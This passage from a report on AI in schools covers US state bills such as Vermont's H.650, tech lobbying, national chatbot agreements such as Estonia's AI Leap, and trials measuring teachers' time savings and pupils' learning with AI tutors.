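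Coffey lists the tests for certification, which included whether a product met curriculum standards, what advantages it had over non-digital methods and whether its maker had designed it explicitly for education. The last test could have been hard for a general chatbot to pass. The state would also have looked at design features such as AI, location tracking and targeted advertising. A company that operated without certification would have risked a fine of $50 a day, up to $10,000.

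Faith Boninger, who has studied marketing in schools for nearly 20 years and takes no money from technology companies, supported the bill. In Boninger (2026), *Testimony re H.650*, she called it "essential to protecting Vermont's children".

SIIA, which represents nearly 400 companies, made the case against it in a letter on 24 February, SIIA's *H650, Educational Technology Products* (2026). It argued that:

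- local schools already vetted products and should keep control of the choice
- a state office might not have the resources to assess thousands of changing tools
- the definition of ed tech was broad enough to cover cloud storage and ordinary office software
- the bill would catch companies whose tools were "used organically by teachers without formal procurement"

The last argument applies to the free accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to individual teachers. Under the bill, a company that let teachers sign up without their district would have needed state approval even if it had no contract with a school. SIIA presented this as a legal trap, but for parents worried about chatbots that no official had reviewed, it would have been one of the main reasons to support the bill.

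SIIA also cited research to show that ed tech works. A 2013 RAND study found large gains from software used alongside ordinary algebra teaching, and a 2016 study found that online maths homework with immediate feedback raised achievement. Both studies are relevant to a bill that covered all educational software, but they concern maths programs from years before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about whether schools should use chatbots. The letter's figure for the time ed tech saves teachers came from a survey by HMH, an education publisher.

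The House passed a much weaker bill on 27 March. It dropped the fines and replaced the requirement to certify products with a report on how the state might do so. The House text, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.650* (2026), would still require companies to register, list their products, and identify those they offered free and those they knew schools were using. Companies would also have to attest that each product complied with privacy law. Districts and parents could have used the registry to find out about tools that had reached classrooms without a contract.

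SIIA still objected. In April it told the Senate's education committee that the state should take a "study-first approach" and write model policies with educators, researchers, disability advocates and companies (SIIA's *Testimony of the Software and Information Industry Association* (2026)). Much of its testimony was against "blanket device restrictions", which the House bill did not contain. SIIA did not oppose every kind of limit. Its preferred model was Virginia's S.B. 568, which, according to K-12 Dive, would have the state draft policies to limit or cap screen time in lessons.

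The Senate then considered banning pupils from using chatbots for learning in school until 30 June 2031, which the industry would have liked even less. The ban appeared in a draft of 30 April, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.650* (2026), which allowed principals to grant exceptions. Senators later reduced the proposed ban to two years and finally dropped it, according to *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, an account by the law firm DRM. Only the registry remained, as part of H.211, a bill about data brokers. The governor signed that bill on 16 June, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* (2026).

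SIIA got most of what it wanted, but its testimony may not have been the reason. Vermont's education agency told lawmakers that it lacked the capacity to write certification standards, and Klein gives this as the reason the sponsors revised the bill. SIIA had made a similar point in February. In May the agency, the state teachers' union and associations of superintendents, principals and school boards proposed their own wording, according to the Vermont Principals Association's *Joint Feedback, H.650, An Act Relating to Educational Technology Products* (2026). Lawmakers could well have listened more to these groups than to an out-of-state trade association.

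### How other bills changed

Tennessee's bill changed even more. The original would have barred pupils in kindergarten through fifth grade from using digital devices at school and their teachers from teaching with them, with exceptions for state tests, virtual schools and disabilities. A Senate amendment instead required districts to write policies that minimise unnecessary screen time, according to LegiList's *HB 2393* (2026). The bill passed the House by 87 votes to 6, as Government Technology's *Tenn. General Assembly Approves Screen Time Limits for K-5* reports, and became law on 21 April, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 2310* (2026).

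Any part the companies played in this change is hard to find. Published accounts attribute it to lawmakers and educators who doubted that the original near-total ban would work. Brown (2026) reports in *Tennessee elementary schools might limit classroom digital device use under pending law* that one worry concerned digital whiteboards. The original ban would have created problems for schools whether or not companies lobbied against it.

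Utah also revised its rules for software. TownLift's *Utah lawmakers propose limits on classroom technology* (2026) reports that the Software Accountability for Education Act, as first proposed, required vendors to meet certain standards before schools could use their products. The law that passed ordered a study and guidance.

Utah's screen-time bill at one stage required classroom technology to be "designed specifically for instructional use". A senator proposed requiring instead that it be "demonstrated to have significant educational value" (Utah Legislature, *Classroom Technology Amendments*, 2026). A general chatbot would probably not meet the original requirement but might meet the proposed one. The amendment does not identify anyone who asked for the change, and teachers who use ordinary software could have wanted it as much as any AI company.

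| State | First version | Later version or result | Objectors in published accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | State certification before schools could use a product | Registry only | SIIA, the education agency and school groups | SIIA; Klein; DRM |
| Tennessee | Near-total device ban in K-5 | District policies to reduce screen time | Lawmakers of both parties and educators | LegiList; Klein; Brown |
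| Missouri | 45 minutes of digital instruction a day in K-5 | District policies, in the version the House passed | Educators | Klein |
| Kansas | Elementary technology ban with limited exceptions | Sponsor plans to reintroduce it | School districts, a teachers' union and the state PTA | Klein |
| Utah (software bill) | Requirements for vendors | Study and guidance | None reported | TownLift; Coffey |
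| Rhode Island | Limits on remote access to cameras, microphones and location data | Passed the House in April | SIIA | Coffey |

Rhode Island is an exception. In *Opposition to Rhode Island HB7895* (2026), SIIA told lawmakers that the Safe School Technology Act would "severely disrupt classroom instruction" and place unfunded burdens on schools, but the House passed the bill. Industry opposition seems to have been most effective where schools or state officials shared it.

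### California's veto

The clearest evidence of lobbying by Google itself concerns a bill about children's use of chatbots in general. California's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have created rules to protect children from AI systems, especially "companion chatbots". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they could lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of AI. Such a ban would presumably have affected chatbots in schools too.

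The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, "so it didn't make it to the governor's desk", according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). The bill did reach Governor Newsom, who vetoed it.

The Daily Journal found some support for her account of the spending, though it could not verify her figure. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million. Both spent much more in the second half of the year and listed AB 1064 among the bills they had worked on, but their totals also cover other bills. The timing makes it plausible that AB 1064 accounted for some of the increase, but it does not establish that lobbying changed Newsom's mind, particularly since he gave a reason that a governor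 could hold without being lobbied.

### What lobbying reports leave out

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together hired 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). That is more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One campaigns for tighter regulation of the industry, but it took the numbers from the companies' own filings.

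Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $9.3 million on lobbying in one quarter. Alphabet had 88 lobbyists and spent $4.1 million, while Microsoft spent $2.6 million, Anthropic nearly $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million. Anthropic's spending was more than four times its total for the same quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's had risen by 82%.

The Academy's $23 million budget averages $1.15 million a quarter, about an eighth of what the four companies spent on federal lobbying. But that lobbying covered everything the companies wanted from Washington, and nobody outside them can say how much of it concerned education.

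A company that employs its own lobbyists must file a report each quarter with its total lobbying spending, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the names of its lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted. It does not have to divide the total by subject. Suppose a Google lobbyist talks to a senator's staff for 50 minutes about competition law and 10 minutes about the LIFT AI Act. The report can list both subjects, but the cost of the whole hour goes into one total. Counting the reports that mention education would not show how much companies spent on it, because a company that lists the subject might have spent $10,000 on it or $1 million.

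Companies also don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill. Endorsements and testimony are much better evidence of their positions. Google made its position clear in its statement for the LIFT AI Act, and SIIA identified in its letters the exact clauses it disliked.

These federal totals leave out lobbying in state capitals such as Montpelier and Sacramento, because states have their own disclosure rules. They also leave out campaign spending. Issue One says the industry's leading figures and companies put more than $190 million into political committees for the 2026 midterm elections, but that money was not specifically about schools either.

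Trade associations make the sums even harder to trace because they speak for many members. SIIA's two submissions on Vermont's H.650 do not name the companies that wanted the association to oppose the bill, so readers cannot tell from them whether Google or Microsoft was involved.

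## Agreements with governments outside the United States

In the United States, companies lobby in Washington and 50 state capitals and still have to persuade school districts one at a time. Many other countries run their schools through a national ministry, so a single agreement can reach most of a country's teachers. OpenAI's agreement in Kazakhstan covers 165,000 educators. By August 2026, all of its American school partners together employed about twice that many people.

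National agreements also tend to combine products and services that American schools get separately. OpenAI's Education for Countries programme, launched in January 2026, offers governments ChatGPT accounts, teacher training, certificates and research on the results. Its first members were Estonia, Greece, Italy's association of university rectors, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore joined in May (OpenAI, 2026). Companies can also reach teachers abroad without going through a ministry, as Anthropic did through the Teach For All network.

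### What governments have signed

Companies usually announce how many people an agreement will reach before they explain its terms. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI promised to bring its Grok chatbot to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years (xAI, 2025). Grok would tutor more than a million students, adjusting to each one's pace. Newsday noted that President Nayib Bukele had already made El Salvador the first country to adopt bitcoin as legal tender. The partners planned to train teachers but had not yet explained how they would audit the system or protect students' data, according to Particle.news' *El Salvador, xAI Set Two-Year Rollout of Grok Tutors*.

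It is unclear who OpenAI's customer is in Kazakhstan. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education* lists five signatories: two ministries, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, the financial services group Freedom Holding, and OpenAI. Freedom Holding Corp. (2025) described a "strategic agreement" with OpenAI and the government. But according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*, the core deal was between OpenAI, Freedom Holding and Bilim Group, a Kazakh ed tech company.

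Kazakhstan's education system gets the licences free, so Freedom Holding presumably pays for them, though OpenAI may have donated or discounted some. If a private sponsor is paying, teachers' access depends on a company that education officials don't control.

| Country | Company and date | Who pays | What is supplied | Training promised | Latest account of delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
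| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft, November 2025 | Not stated | AI tools for more than 200,000 students and educators | For the same group | Plan, as of January 2026 | Singer |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI, November 2025 | Free to schools; Freedom Holding is a party | 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences, 100,000 of them for staff in preschools, schools and vocational colleges | Preparation for using AI | 84,000 trained and 44,000 active, as of May 2026 | The Astana Times; OpenAI |
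| El Salvador | xAI, December 2025 | Not stated | Grok tutoring for more than a million students | Planned, no number given | Plan, as of December 2025 | xAI; Particle.news |
| Thailand | Microsoft, June 2025 | Free to students | Online AI lessons for hundreds of thousands of students | 150,000 teachers | Plan, as of January 2026 | Singer |
| India | OpenAI, 2025 | Not stated | ChatGPT for teachers in government schools | Not stated | Pledge, as of January 2026 | Singer |

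Kazakhstan has the most detailed delivery figures in the table. The number of educators who had finished the training was about half the number of licences, and the number of active users was about a quarter. The active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. These figures show that educators used the chatbot, but not whether they planned a term's lessons with it or just tried it for an afternoon.

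OpenAI presented these numbers in May as "concrete signals of positive impact". It also reported that over a million students in Jordan had "engaged" with an AI assistant called Siraj, and that educators in Slovakia said they saved around five hours a week. Six months later, in a report on its partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, OpenAI stated that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advised governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026). By that standard, the May figures show only adoption.

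### How Estonia set up AI Leap

Estonia decided what it wanted from a chatbot before giving one to its pupils. Its programme, AI Leap (TI-hüpe in Estonian), is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers and the internet into every Estonian school in the 1990s. According to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the ministry and the president's Digital Council developed the idea with help from technology entrepreneurs, including Taavet Hinrikus and Jaan Tallinn. They created a foundation in 2025 to run the programme. AI Leap negotiated with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and planned to test ChatGPT and Gemini that summer.

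Estonia's programme had a first-year budget of €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private sponsors such as the telecoms company Telia, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. About 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers are taking part, so the budget is roughly €160 per person. The AFT's Academy has $11.50 a year for each teacher it hopes to train. The comparison is loose because Estonia's money also covers an app for pupils and a research study, but it suggests that a national programme can attempt much more.

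The private half should come to €2 million, but slides by the foundation's chief executive, Ivo Visak, list private support of "over €1 million" from more than 30 supporters (TI-hüpe (2026)). The lower figure might exclude gifts in kind.

### What Estonia asked of its suppliers

Estonia's main demand concerned the chatbot's behaviour, and researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to adapt ChatGPT so that it would respond to pupils with questions. When a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for testing the app, such as whether it helps pupils plan, catch their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. The developers adjust the app when it doesn't meet them.

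The other requirements covered language, privacy and safety:

- The app replies in Estonian except in language lessons, and keeps its answers short.
- OpenAI may not train its models on pupils' conversations.
- The app must recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the pupil to Estonian support services.
- All data must stay in Europe.

In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak said pupils often use chatbots like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal matters. He wanted a pupil in trouble to get Estonia's emergency number, 112, instead of the American 911. He also said a new law treats pupils' chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the pupil's consent, even if a pupil has written something worrying. American school editions give administrators much more access. Estonia's rule protects pupils from surveillance,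 but it makes schools more dependent on the software to detect a crisis.

A country with 20,000 pupils in the programme is not an important market for OpenAI, so its purchasing power can't explain much of its success in the negotiations. It could offer a nationwide trial in a school system with some of Europe's best test scores, and a model that OpenAI could show to other governments. That advantage may not last if many countries offer the same thing. Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu has also warned that other countries may find Estonia's approach hard to copy, in Education Technology Society's *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*

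Estonia also tried to avoid depending on one company by giving teachers both ChatGPT and Gemini. In *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*, Markeviciute (2026) praised this choice and said the worst option for a ministry was to buy one company's licences nationwide without continuing support for teachers. However, most teachers surveyed in spring 2026 used ChatGPT, and only a third used Gemini.

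AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's ethics centre, which listed dependence on outside suppliers among its concerns. A price rise could burden the state budget, a service could fail, and an app under foreign control could pass on values that conflict with Estonia's. The experts also cautioned that a replacement built in Estonia might be worse and less secure. They worked from 22 January to 30 June 2026, but pupils got the app in late January, so the assessment came too late to affect the decision to launch.

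### Teachers before pupils

Upper secondary teachers got free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025, about five months before the national release of the pupils' app. The foundation trained two lead teachers in each school, who organised groups where colleagues compared what worked in their own subjects. Visak preferred this to top-down courses, which he thought teachers forgot once they were back in class.

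The delay was only partly deliberate. The ministry had planned to launch with pupils and teachers in September 2025, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until parliament amended the law in December. During the wait, the foundation tested the app on about 900 pupils, who generally liked getting questions instead of answers.

Support varied between schools. By the end of the first year, 67% had active teacher groups. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026 and found large differences between the schools. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password (Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026)). Five schools are too few to describe the country, but they show that basic account problems can hold up even a well-organised national programme.

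### The first year's results

The foundation reached nearly every school and then missed its targets for use. Of the country's 156 upper secondary schools, 154 joined. Visak's slides give these figures for ChatGPT in May 2026:

| | Pupils | Teachers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 19,674 | 5,174 | |
| Opened an account | 12,417 (62%) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
| Used it that month, as a share of account holders | 5,705 (46%) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |

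Only 29% of the invited pupils used the app that month. Apolitical reports that the programme is not trying to increase use for its own sake, although a 60% target seems to conflict with that.

Pupils who answered a survey rated their overall satisfaction at 3.07 out of 5, below the target of 4.2. The share unlikely to recommend the app was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share keen to do so. Some complained that it asked too many questions, and one wrote that "ordinary ChatGPT is better". Only 182 pupils responded, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

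The questions that pupils complained about are the feature that Estonia's psychologists wanted. A tutor that makes pupils do the work may get worse ratings than one that does it for them, and still teach them more. But pupils can switch to the ordinary version of ChatGPT for free. OpenAI supplies both the app that Estonia negotiated and its main competitor, and an agreement about the school version can't control which one pupils use on their phones. The foundation plans to make the app more flexible in its second year.

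Teachers' use of AI grew quickly. In late 2024, 47% told researchers that they had never used it in their work. By spring 2026, 95% of the nearly 800 teachers in a programme survey had used it, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). AI Leap doesn't account for all of this increase. Apolitical puts the rise during the school year at 20 percentage points, less than half of the difference between the two surveys, and teachers keen on AI may have been more likely to respond.

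Teachers estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week, compared with the five hours reported in Slovakia. Their teaching changed more slowly. Between autumn and spring, the share who had changed the homework they set because of AI rose from 66% to 71%, and the share who had changed how they assess pupils rose from 29% to 31%. The surveys had 1,117 and 880 respondents, and these small increases could partly reflect differences in who answered.

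None of this measures whether pupils learned more. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI that involves more than 9,000 pupils and combines chat logs with standardised tests and measures of motivation and persistence. Apolitical expected findings in late 2026, but Visak's slides list interim results for the 2026–27 school year and the full impact study for 2027–28. OpenAI's November report contained no learning results. The company is a partner in the trial of its own product, which falls short of the independence it recommends, though the universities' involvement and a commitment to publish should help offset this.

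AI Leap expanded before those results arrived. In September 2026 it moved into vocational schools and the new tenth grades, planning to reach 38,000 more pupils. Teachers of younger children would get tools and training, but their pupils would not yet get the app, an approach some schools considered too hesitant (Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026). Laura Kalda, the foundation's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was waiting for the impact study. The programme aims to encourage wise use, but her colleague Armas Riives told the committee that "nobody knows what is the 'wise' use of AI" (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

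### UNICEF's warning and the case for speed

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has urged governments to be careful. Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist there, wrote that the earlier One Laptop per Child programme had led to "wasted expenditure and poor learning outcomes", and that unguided AI "may actively de-skill students and teachers", Singer reported.

Governments have given several reasons for moving quickly anyway. Kazakhstan hopes to cut teachers' paperwork and make lessons more personal, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*. El Salvador and xAI emphasise equal access for rural children. Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, argued that doing nothing was "the worst option" because pupils were already using AI.

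OpenAI encourages the sense of urgency. In its *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who runs the company's work with governments, warned that countries slow to use advanced AI "risk falling behind in ways that will be difficult to reverse". His evidence was that some countries use ChatGPT's advanced features three times as much per person as others. This difference in the use of OpenAI's product does not show that schoolchildren lose anything by waiting a year or two.

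Kallas has the stronger argument, and it exposes a weakness in the comparison with laptops. One Laptop per Child reached many pupils who would otherwise have had no computer, but most Estonian pupils would have had ChatGPT even without AI Leap, since surveys before the programme found that between 64% and 90% were using such tools. A school version that responds with questions could be better than ChatGPT, even if it is worse than no chatbot. The argument is weaker where a national agreement would give many children their first regular access to a chatbot, as may be true in parts of rural El Salvador.

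Vosloo's concern about unguided use is also an argument for guidance more than for licences. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 teenagers in ten European countries by the think tank ThinkYoung, 79% had used AI for homework but only 47% had been shown how. Of those without a teacher's guidance, 36% had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. This is consistent with Vosloo's concern, but it does not prove that guidance caused the difference, because schools that offer guidance may differ in other ways.

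Some governments have responded without giving every pupil an account. Greece issued rules for secondary schools in May 2026. According to OpenAI, they make participation voluntary, require supervision by trained teachers and a privacy assessment beforehand, and forbid fully automated grading. Iceland has moved more slowly still. During the 2025–26 school year, several hundred teachers tried Gemini or Claude for tasks such as lesson planning, but pupils were not given the chatbots. Researchers at the University of Iceland were to study the trial afterwards.

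## Whether training and access deliver what was promised

Most school systems that adopted AI did so before anyone had measured its effects on their teachers and pupils. They relied on promises that teachers would learn to use it well and save time, and that pupils would learn more. Researchers have since found that AI can save teachers time, though much less than teachers estimate in surveys. Trials of pupils' learning have had mixed results, and almost nobody has tested whether training makes teachers better at using AI.

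### Training, guidance and skill

The share of teachers with no training in using generative AI in the classroom fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 42% in the winter of 2025–26, according to *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026). Only 22% had attended several sessions and 9% were getting continuing training, so roughly a quarter of all teachers had presumably attended just one session.

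Guidance from schools is much rarer. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports on a survey of 2,069 public school teachers that the polling company Gallup began in February 2026. Only 18% had formal guidance on using AI, meaning a written policy or official instructions. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation with a principal, and 34% had none. Most teachers had no guidance of any kind for some of the most sensitive tasks, with 58% lacking it for grading and feedback and 69% for one-on-one tutoring. Teachers in higher-income schools were somewhat more likely to have guidance.

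A teacher can learn to write prompts at a company's workshop and still not know whether the school allows AI to grade essays. Many teachers use AI anyway. Education Week reported that the share using AI tools at least a little rose from 34% in December 2023 to 61% in July 2025. According to Sparks, they still used the tools most often for basic lesson plans and administrative work.

Anthony Salutari, a high school principal in Connecticut, told Heubeck that he had found it easier to train teachers to save time with AI than to train them to teach with it. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, Google's training partner, wants schools to go further and show teachers how to use AI to adapt lessons to different pupils or assess how a pupil reached an answer. Of 651 teachers surveyed in early 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching and 24% were only slightly eager.

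Neither these figures nor the companies' counts of enrolments and badges measure skill. A better test would be to give teachers an AI-written lesson containing errors before and after a course, and compare how many they correct. No completed trial of this kind appears to exist for any of the companies' courses.

The closest test is a trial planned for February to May 2027 in English colleges for 16- to 19-year-olds. Some departments will get a short guide to Microsoft's Copilot, while the rest carry on as usual and may use other AI tools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. Researchers will compare the two groups' planning time and the quality of their materials. Because teachers without the guide can use AI too, the trial should provide some evidence on the value of instruction as well as access. But the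 Behavioural Insights Team, which is also evaluating the trial, wrote the guide, so the results will not show whether Microsoft's own courses work.

### How much time teachers save

In an April 2025 Gallup survey of 2,232 American teachers, those who used AI every week estimated that it saved them almost six hours a week, according to KTVZ's *Survey*. That would be about 12% of the 50-hour week that teachers reported in the Walton Family Foundation's *Teachers AI Report* (2025). The teachers had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. OpenAI's figure of five hours for Slovakia and the 1.8 hours in Estonia's survey were also teachers' estimates.

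Researchers can avoid this guesswork by running trials, in which they choose at random which teachers use AI and compare the two groups' hours. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for education research, has funded two such trials of lesson planning.

The first trial took place in the summer term of 2024, with 259 science teachers at 68 schools. One group used ChatGPT for ten weeks, with an online guide, and the other avoided generative AI. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) found that a typical teacher in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing science lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds in the second half of the trial, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a saving of 25 minutes, or 31%. Experts who did not know which group had produced the materials found no evidence of a difference in quality.

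Those classes made up only about five hours of teaching a week, according to *AI*, an article by NFER, which ran the trial. A teacher with 20 hours of lessons a week who saved time at the same rate in every subject would gain about an hour and 40 minutes. That is useful, but less than a third of the six hours in Gallup's survey. The survey probably covered more kinds of work, such as grading and emails, which could explain part of the difference.

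The second trial tested Aila, an AI lesson planner made by Oak National Academy, a public body that produces curriculum materials in England. It involved 464 teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds in autumn 2025, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Teachers with Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, and their materials were no worse. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial may understate how much time a teacher would save by using AI for the first time.

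Oak had suggested a much larger benefit when it launched Aila. About 60 teachers reported saving around three and a half hours a week on planning, according to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*. But teachers in the trial who did not use Aila spent only 3 hours and 19 minutes on preparation in total. The earlier group may have done more planning than most, or overestimated the saving.

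Even the 49 minutes is a little puzzling, because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. For a teacher with 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two, so Aila would have had to save nearly half an hour on each. This is possible if teachers kept it for lessons they would otherwise have written from scratch. But the researchers measured time through weekly diaries, and teachers who knew they were testing a time-saving tool may have filled these in differently. The foundation gave the trial a "high" security rating, meaning it has a high degree of confidence in the result.

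In both trials, teachers used AI less as the weeks went on. Fewer than one in five teachers in the Aila group thought it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

Teachers who spend less time on planning do not always work a shorter week. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reported on an English study in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours and one in ten said it had added work. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial often spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching, which may benefit their pupils but does not give teachers the free evenings that some advocates have promised.

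### The effect on pupils when teachers use AI

A lesson plan that experts approve can still work badly in class. In spring 2025, researchers gave some teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and adapted to the national curriculum. The trial involved 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils and lasted about ten weeks. Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

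Their pupils found lessons less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report that intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn for its own sake, fell by 0.11 standard deviations. This small drop would take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Average exam results did not change, but pupils of lower-performing teachers did worse.

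Teachers accepted most of the AI's materials with little revision. In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, lead author Alp Sungu said he suspects that good teachers treat such material as a first draft while weaker ones use it as it is. The researchers did not watch lessons or analyse the materials, so they could not test this. Teachers in the comparison group were also free to use other AI tools.

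An earlier American trial had the opposite result for weaker staff. Researchers gave some of 900 maths tutors an AI system that suggested what to say next as they taught. Their pupils mastered more topics, and pupils of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed both trials for Stanford University. The American system gave tutors expert advice during lessons, while the Turkish one mainly wrote materials that teachers had to judge for themselves.

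New teachers and those less sure of their subject saved the most time with Aila. They may also be the least able to notice flaws in an AI-written lesson. This is a strong argument for training, but it does not show that existing courses teach the judgement these teachers need.

### Do pupils learn more?

Walker and colleagues published the latest version of their review in November 2026. They included only studies that could credibly separate the effect of AI from other causes, most of them randomised trials. They found 52 such studies, up from 20 in March, and 42 of these were about students' use of AI. Many took place in universities, however, and only five of the new studies of students were in American K-12 schools.

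The reviewers concluded that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. No study has yet shown that gains last long term.

#### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known warning comes from a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways of practising maths over four 90-minute sessions:

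- without AI
- with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT
- with a tutoring version of GPT-4 that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers

Two AI chatbots helped pupils solve more practice problems but did not improve their scores on a later test taken without any help, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. For every 100 practice problems that pupils solved without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot solved 148 and those with a tutoring chatbot solved 227. On the test, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% worse than the pupils who had practised without AI, and the tutoring chatbot group scored about the same as them.

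OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The problem may remain, though, because pupils can copy correct answers too.

Data from ALEKS, an American maths platform, suggest that something similar has happened outside experiments. Researchers compared text problems, which pupils can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they cannot. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, and the data do not show who used it, but the pattern is hard to explain without chatbots.

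Older students may be better at using a general chatbot to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic. Those given AI knew more than the others immediately afterward and a week later. But the same paper describes a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto, and those with ChatGPT did no better than those without it.

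Students' opinions are a poor guide to what they have learned. In a trial with 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered more than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

#### A tutor that pupils rarely asked

Khanmigo, the tutor that Microsoft supports, asks pupils guiding questions instead of giving them answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it over two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school they chose one or two of the three grades at random. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions, while the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software.

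Grades with Khanmigo gained about 1.3 percentile ranks more per term, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. For pupils who took part for a full year, the estimated gain was 0.14 standard deviations. At about $15 per pupil a year, this is good value compared with human tutoring, which often costs several thousand dollars.

But pupils would probably have gained about as much from Khan Academy without AI, judging by earlier research on its exercises. Although 96% tried Khanmigo, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

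In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically by default, but there was no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. This suggests that few pupils will ask a chatbot for help just because it opens automatically.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion trial intended to make better use of pupils' mistakes. Some of the nearly 7,000 American middle school pupils in the trial received AI hints and explanations during a single maths class. The AI helped them answer the next question correctly, but it slowed their practice and did not improve their overall results a week later. There was a marginal gain on one type of question when pupils had to answer three in a row correctly before moving on. Philip Oreopoulos told FutureEd that he did not want to call AI a "game changer", though he saw hints of a benefit.

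#### Gains with a teacher in charge

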